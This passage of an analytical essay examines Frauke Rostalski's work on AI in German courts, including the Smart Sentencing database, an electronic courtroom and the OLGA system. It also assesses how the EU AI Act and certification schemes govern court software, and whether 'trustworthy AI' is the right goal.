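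The white paper suggests that parties in simple cases might one day be allowed to waive their right to a human judge, with no disadvantage to those who refuse. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own reading of Article 92. If the constitution gives judicial power only to humans, it does so for everyone's sake, and two litigants cannot change that by agreement. The proposal would probably need a constitutional amendment. It comes from the whole group, so it does not show that Rostalski has softened her position.

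### Smart Sentencing

Rostalski's own court software belongs on the middle level. Smart Sentencing began in Cologne in 2018 to try to make German sentences more consistent. German statutes give judges a wide range, and many courts choose sentences within it using informal local "house tariffs" that outsiders never see. *Using Probabilistic Soft Logic to Improve Information Extraction in the Legal Domain* (Kirsch, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2020), which Rostalski co-wrote, cites differences of up to 15 per cent between north and south for the same crime. The Lamarr Institute's *Guilty or innocent*, an article by a project partner, puts sentences in Bavarian regions about 37 per cent above the national average. The two figures evidently measure different things. Some of the gap may also be justified, because the study behind the 15 per cent figure used about 1.5 million decisions from the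 federal criminal register, which Rostalski and Völkening say contains too little detail about each case.

Rostalski and Völkening reject American-style sentencing guidelines as the remedy. These tables convert the features of an offence into a penalty, and they favour features that are easy to count. Judges must give special reasons for departing from them, which may discourage busy judges from doing so. Rostalski and Völkening would have judges start from the sentence that courts usually impose in a typical case, then raise or lower it for the particular offence.

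Judges need to find comparable judgments for this, and Germany produces about 800,000 a year. The German Jurists' Conference heard a proposal for a national sentencing database in 2018, and Rostalski described the idea as still under discussion in October 2023. Simple keyword searches fail because one judge writes that the defendant "confessed" and another that he "admitted the facts alleged". People on the project therefore label sample judgments by hand. A neural network learns from these to recognise the same information in new texts, and the results go into a searchable database. In Rostalski's example, a judge searches for thefts worth 100 to 150 euros in which the defendant confessed, had no record and returned the goods, and the database lists every matching judgment.

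The 2020 paper tested the extraction step on 146 hand-labelled theft judgments. The researchers combined neural networks with probabilistic soft logic, a method that gives each statement a truth value between 0 and 1 and each rule a weight. For a rule of the form "if A, then B", the violation is max(A − B, 0). Suppose the networks assign a probability of 90 per cent to a judgment imposing no fine, but 70 per cent to "900 euros" being the amount of a fine. The rule "if there is no fine, there is no amount" then has A = 0.9 and B = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, a violation of 0.6. The method squares this, multiplies it by the rule's weight, and searches for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. The 900 euros may then be classified as something other than a fine.

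The system extracted 88.6 per cent of the values correctly with the rules, against 86.4 per cent for the best version without them. Judging by the scores, the test set had 23 judgments with eight values each, so the rules improved the result by four values out of 184. Kirsch and colleagues call the data set very small. The eight values were mostly dates, places and penalties. Previous convictions were the only sentencing factor among them, so the test does not show that the system could find confessions and returned goods, as Rostalski's search requires.

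One of the rules is also questionable, because it makes the system more likely to record a prison sentence when the defendant has previous convictions. That link usually holds, but a database meant to show how courts sentence should not be biased towards what researchers already expect. Clear wording in the judgment can outweigh the rule, so the effect may be small.

A larger problem is that many cases leave no full written judgment. German courts may shorten their written reasons when nobody appeals, and Rostalski and Völkening concede that such judgments are of little or no use for comparison. Many petty thefts end in a penal order without a trial. The database could therefore have the fewest usable judgments for the everyday cases in which judges most need a common standard.

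### Does the tool suggest sentences?

In her 2023 opinion, Rostalski describes Smart Sentencing in two ways. In the section on the three levels, she says it gives judges "algorithm-based suggestions" for the sentence, drawn from comparable cases. Later she writes that the AI itself makes no suggestions about the sentence and only sorts information, and that the tool is therefore not a step towards a robot judge.

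The statements are compatible if "the AI" means the neural network, which labels old judgments, and "the tool" means the whole database, which shows the judge what other courts imposed. But the distinction matters less to a judge using the tool. If the search returns forty similar thefts and most ended in a fine of 30 daily rates, the judge has received a suggestion, whichever part of the software produced it. Automation bias can lead the judge to rely too much on that number, just as it can with an explicit recommendation. The 2019 article even envisages statistics that isolate the effect of a single factor, which would bring the tool closer to recommending a sentence.

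Rostalski says people can and should check the network's work. A judge can open a listed judgment and see whether it mentions a confession, but she cannot check the judgments the network wrongly left out, because she never sees them. Finding those omissions would require regular audits of random samples.

When judges should have to give reasons also remains unresolved. Rostalski and Völkening require judges to justify a departure from the typical case, although they criticise American guidelines for creating a similar hurdle. Rostalski and Janal reject a rule that would require reasons only when a judge departs from a system's recommendation. The sensible solution is to ask judges for reasons whether or not they depart.

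The section 175 problem also arises here, since a database of old sentences preserves old values. Rostalski and Völkening answer that comparison only guides the judge and that the typical case must change as society's legitimate values change. Their design helps because judges can read the old judgments and ignore the outdated ones, which they could not do with an inference hidden in a neural network. In *Algorithmenbasierte Systeme in der Strafzumessung*, Yanik (2025) likewise finds sentencing support lawful in principle if judicial independence and the defendant's rights remain fully protected.

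### The electronic courtroom and German practice

Rostalski's second project dealt with the old-fashioned way Germany's regional courts record serious criminal trials. The official record covers formalities and the course of the hearing but usually not what witnesses said, so the judges rely on their own notes, which they take while running the trial.

Rostalski's team built a laboratory courtroom at the University of Cologne with partners including the Cologne regional court and the technology company Fujitsu. In simulated trials, the system recorded sound and video and used speech recognition to produce a transcript. A judge could search the text for a passage and then watch the witness say it. Rostalski argues that judges would listen better if they wrote less. More controversially, a judge who replaces one who drops out might use the recording to catch up. At present, losing a judge can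 force a trial to start again. The white paper warns that recordings could inhibit witnesses or be leaked, and that judges might need more time to review them than to review their notes.

The law does not yet provide for the audio recording that an expert commission recommended in 2021. The justice ministry presented a draft in November 2022, and the Bundestag passed a bill a year later, but the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, sent it to the mediation committee. The bill lapsed when the Bundestag's term ended in 2025. By September 2026 the Universität zu Köln listed both the electronic courtroom and the sentencing database among the chair's completed projects.

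In 2025 and 2026, German courts used AI mainly to manage large numbers of similar cases. The best-known system is OLGA, which the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart introduced in November 2022, when it had about 13,000 lawsuits over manipulated diesel engines. OLGA reads the files, extracts details such as engine type, mileage and purchase price, and assigns each case to a group that reflects the court's earlier decisions. Judges chose the criteria and still decide every case. Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia have also worked on their own language model for the courts, the kind of state-built system Rostalski prefers.

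OLGA groups lawsuits according to the court's case law, so its work is not purely administrative, even though it looks that way. If it puts a lawsuit in the wrong group, the judge may start with the wrong precedent, and a judge with hundreds of similar files has little time to notice the mistake.

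## The EU AI Act, certification and trustworthy AI

Whether and how a German court may use a program like OLGA now depends partly on European law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 (*Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates*), and the European Union adopted the final text in 2024 (*Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). Rostalski commented on the draft while legislators were still negotiating it, and during the same years she worked on a certificate for AI systems.

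### Four levels of risk

The Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. *Das neue Recht der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Wendt and Wendt 2024) distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans uses with an unacceptable risk, such as "social scoring", in which someone rates people by their general behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated matters. It allows high-risk systems, subject to strict duties. High-risk systems include AI used in products such as medical devices or for listed sensitive purposes, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers and assisting judges. At the third level the risk is deception, so a company must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Most other AI, such as a spam filter, carries minimal risk and almost no duties.

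The same language model can therefore fall into the lowest risk level when it suggests recipes and into the high-risk level when an employer uses it to rank applicants. The 2021 draft had no separate rules for such general-purpose models, but legislators added them later.

The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data, document how the system works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The organisation that uses it must assign competent people to that oversight. A public body must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses the system.

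### Rostalski and Weiss on the draft

In 2021, Rostalski and her Cologne colleague Erik Weiss published an article on the draft AI Act in a journal on digitalisation and law that she co-edits. The article covers the definition of AI, the banned practices, the high-risk systems and the role of trust in certification. That October they also held an online conference, the Universität zu Köln's *Zertifizierung und der KI-Verordnungsentwurf der Europäischen Kommission* (2021).

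The final text of the AI Act defines AI more narrowly than Rostalski does. She thinks the term rightly includes simple programs that follow rules written by experts, and she refers to her article with Weiss for the details. The draft was broad enough to cover such programs, but the final definition requires a system to infer for itself how to produce its output, and the recitals (the explanatory statements before the articles) exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. The Act therefore doesn't cover a calculator that works out a fine from a table drawn up by lawyers. Such a calculator is less dangerous than a neural network because anyone can read its rules, but a busy judge may rely on it just as uncritically.

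The second commentary is their chapter on prohibited practices in Hilgendorf and Roth-Isigkeit's *Die neue Verordnung der EU zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023). It examines each of the draft's three conditions for banning subliminal manipulation. The technique had to work outside the person's consciousness, be intended to materially change behaviour, and be at least likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

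Suppose a betting app shows a customer false messages about other people's winnings, and he loses his savings. This ban would hardly have applied, because he reads the messages consciously and his loss is financial. The final text also covers deliberately deceptive techniques and no longer requires a harmful purpose if the effect occurs. The harm must be significant, but it can be financial.

Rostalski and Weiss ended the chapter with suggestions for how the rest of the legislative process should handle emotion recognition, biometric categorisation (sorting people by bodily features) and AI in the courts. The legislators later tightened the rules on the first two. The Act bans software that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This settles the Ethics Council's disagreement about schools in favour of the stricter members, at least for emotion recognition.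 The Act also bans the use of biometric data to deduce someone's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. It does not ban emotion recognition in police interviews, though other laws may.

AI for courts stayed in the high-risk class. Rostalski has since cited the chapter for both the savings AI offers courts and the danger of automation bias. The high-risk class fits this mixed view better than a ban would.

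### Court software under Articles 10, 13 and 14

In her 2023 opinion, Rostalski linked three articles of the draft AI Act to dangers of AI in court. Article 10, on data quality, addresses discrimination, Article 13, on transparency, addresses the black box problem, and Article 14 addresses the lack of human control. She concluded that the draft dealt with these problems at least in principle and offered important first steps.

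Article 10 of the draft required data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. The final text requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible", and adds a duty to prevent and reduce any bias the developer finds.

Research in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022), a volume that Rostalski edited, supports this apparent retreat. The computer scientists Felix Neutatz and Ziawasch Abedjan describe an experiment with clean and uncleaned versions of two data sets. Cleaning the training data on flight delays made predictions more accurate, but cleaning the training data from the US census made them less accurate on new data that still contained errors. Neutatz and Abedjan also warn that common methods of filling in missing values favour what is typical of the majority, so a more complete data set can represent minorities worse. For courts, the duty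 to look for bias is more important, because even an archive free of typing errors preserves old prejudices.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the results. Rostalski connects this to the right to a fair trial, but the user here is the court, and it is the defendant who needs to understand the proceedings. The final text partly addresses this with the new Article 86, which lets a person significantly affected by a decision demand a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in it and of the decision's main elements. A court could still give a true but not very helpful answer, such as that the program had found forty similar cases and the judge had considered them.

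Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, disregard its results and stop it. It also explicitly mentions automation bias. Rostalski thinks the article reflects her constitutional view that no uncontrolled system may replace a judge. The article is weaker than that, because a program that issued judgments might comply if an official were merely present and able to stop it. A recital in the final Act adds that a human must still make the final decision, but recitals only guide interpretation, so a firm ban on robot judges still has to come from the German constitution.

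The final Act also adds an exemption that was not in the draft. A system for a listed purpose is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. OLGA's developers could argue that sorting lawsuits is preparatory. The developers of Smart Sentencing would have a harder time making that argument, since judges are supposed to take the sentences it finds into account.

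The bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for AI in products. But the European standards organisations were late with the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. In 2026, Parliament and Council agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, including courts, and 2 August 2028 for products. Under the 2024 text, older systems that public authorities already use need not comply until August 2030. The protections for defendants that Rostalski described in 2023 therefore do not apply yet.

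### How certification is meant to work

The EU AI Act, like its draft, lets developers assess their own court software without approval from an outside examiner. An independent certificate could fill this gap.

Rostalski's certification project belongs to KI.NRW, the AI platform of North Rhine-Westphalia. *Vertrauenswürdiger Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, by Cremers, Englander and colleagues, sets out the plan. Its thirteen authors, who include the philosopher Markus Gabriel, came from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the universities of Bonn and Cologne. Rostalski was one of three project leaders. The team derives requirements from ethics and law, tries them out on real applications and collects them in a catalogue, which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security helps to write. Accredited, neutral examiners then use the catalogue to test AI systems.

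The team divided the examination into six fields so that a different kind of expert could take each one. For a sentencing database, the examination might go as follows (the example is not from the white paper). Under fairness, examiners would change a defendant's nationality and see whether the search returned harsher sentences. Under transparency, they would ask whether a judge could tell why a judgment appeared in the results. Autonomy and control would cover whether judges could easily ignore the tool. Data protection would cover whether anyone could identify the people in old cases, and security would cover attacks and accidents. Reliability is the field most specific to AI, because a neural network may do well on familiar judgments and fail on unusual wording.

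The white paper also responds to the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the Commission published in April 2019. Rostalski commented on the guidelines separately with the lawyers Fruzsina Molnár-Gábor and Timo Rademacher, in a booklet from the Berlin-Brandenburgische Akademie der Wissenschaften (2020). Cremers and colleagues object that the guidelines are mostly general, leave out the law and give examiners nothing definite to test. This criticism is fair if guidelines are to be the basis for a certificate. But the six fields leave out one of the guidelines' concerns, the effects of AI on society and the environment, which an examiner can hardly measure by testing a single product.

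Testing can prove only a limited amount, even within the six fields. If examiners check n randomly chosen cases and find no error, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/n. After reading 3,000 judgments without error, the database might still misread one in 1,000, which could mean 800 mistakes a year across about 800,000 new German judgments. The calculation also assumes that future judgments resemble the tested ones.

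A system may also change after the test. Rostalski notes that even developers cannot always foresee how a self-learning system will modify itself. Many systems stop learning before sale, but their makers keep updating them. A certificate therefore covers only the version tested, and examiners need a rule for when to test again. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the developer planned and documented the change from the start.

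Accuracy also does not show that a system has good reasons. In her chapter for Rostalski's volume, the lawyer Giesela Rühl describes a 2002 experiment in which a computer predicted whether the US Supreme Court would uphold or overturn lower courts' rulings. It used six facts about each case, such as the area of law and the type of claimant, and applied no legal rules. It was right in 75 per cent of cases, against 59.1 per cent for legal experts. Examiners could certify such a program as the more reliable forecaster, but a litigant would learn nothing from it about why she should lose. Rostalski objects to opaque court software because, in her view, law depends on giving people reasons for restricting their freedom.

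A certificate cannot settle whether anyone should use an AI system. Cremers and colleagues mention a trial of facial recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station, which critics found too inaccurate. They write that better software would solve that problem but leave open whether the law should permit such surveillance at all.

Fraunhofer IAIS published an examination catalogue in 2021. In September 2026 the Universität zu Köln still listed the follow-up project "Zertifizierte KI" ("Certified AI") as a current project of Rostalski's chair, and KITQAR, a project on quality standards for AI training data, as completed. A developer who follows an officially recognised European standard benefits from a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act, which a German seal alone does not provide.

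### The volume on trustworthy use

Rostalski's volume is about what consumers need from AI regulation. It grew out of a conference on consumer law that the Federal Ministry of Justice held in July 2021. The environment ministry then took over responsibility for consumer protection and replaced the justice ministry as co-editor. Rostalski's short report for the conference, *Verbraucherrechtstage 2021 „Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), set out the questions, including what makes training data good, how much companies must explain and how consumers can enforce their rights. Lawyers and computer scientists contributed fifteen chapters to the volume. Philipp Hacker and Lauri Wessel examine the draft Act's rules on training data, Ruth Janal writes about trade secrets, and Bettina Berendt asks whether the draft would lead to the next "transparency fallacy".

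Rostalski's own chapter starts from the concern that consumers who distrust AI may reject even applications that would help them. She therefore wants clear standards, along with certificates that let people judge what they are buying. She asks for explainability, meaning that someone can name the main factors behind a particular decision, rather than complete transparency, which would mean tracing everything a system does and is rarely feasible. She wants more explainability from systems that can do more damage.

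In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Schufa, the country's best-known credit agency, did not have to reveal exactly how it calculated credit scores, because the formula was a trade secret. Rostalski saw this as a serious obstacle for consumers and asked whether legislators should strengthen their right to information, if necessary through court procedure. The EU's Court of Justice took a step in this direction in February 2025, when it ruled that a company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the consumer may see.

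Rostalski considers voluntary certificates insufficient for systems that intrude deeply on people's rights, and mandatory official approval appropriate. This is the most demanding proposal in the chapter, and the AI Act follows it only in part. The Act requires an outside check for many products with AI and some biometric systems, but not for credit scoring, recruitment or court software. Official approval would slow down small developers, but under voluntary certification a job applicant cannot choose a certified system, because the employer decides which one to use.

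### Is trust the right goal?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, attacked its central idea as soon as the guidelines appeared. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, observes that nearly everyone agrees AI should be trustworthy, but it remains unclear what that means.

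Rostalski has an answer to the conceptual point, whether or not she intended one. The titles of her volume and of the KI.NRW white paper both refer to the trustworthy *use* of AI, and people are responsible for how AI is used. On this reading, a court's use of software is trustworthy if the developers, examiners and judges can be relied on to do their jobs. This agrees with the Ethics Council's view that only people bear responsibility. Even a critical commentary in the Tagesspiegel on the Commission's later plans praised the ideal of trustworthiness.

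Governments and companies also want trust because it helps them sell AI, and a seal can increase trust without making anything safer. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued more generally that the aim should be well-placed trust, which includes distrusting what deserves it. Some distrust is useful in a courtroom, but Rostalski's chapter treats it mainly as an obstacle to progress. A judge who sees an official seal on a sentencing database may check its results less carefully, which would worsen the automation bias that Rostalski warns about. A certificate for such a tool should therefore show the judge which kinds of cases the examiners did not test and where they found mistakes.
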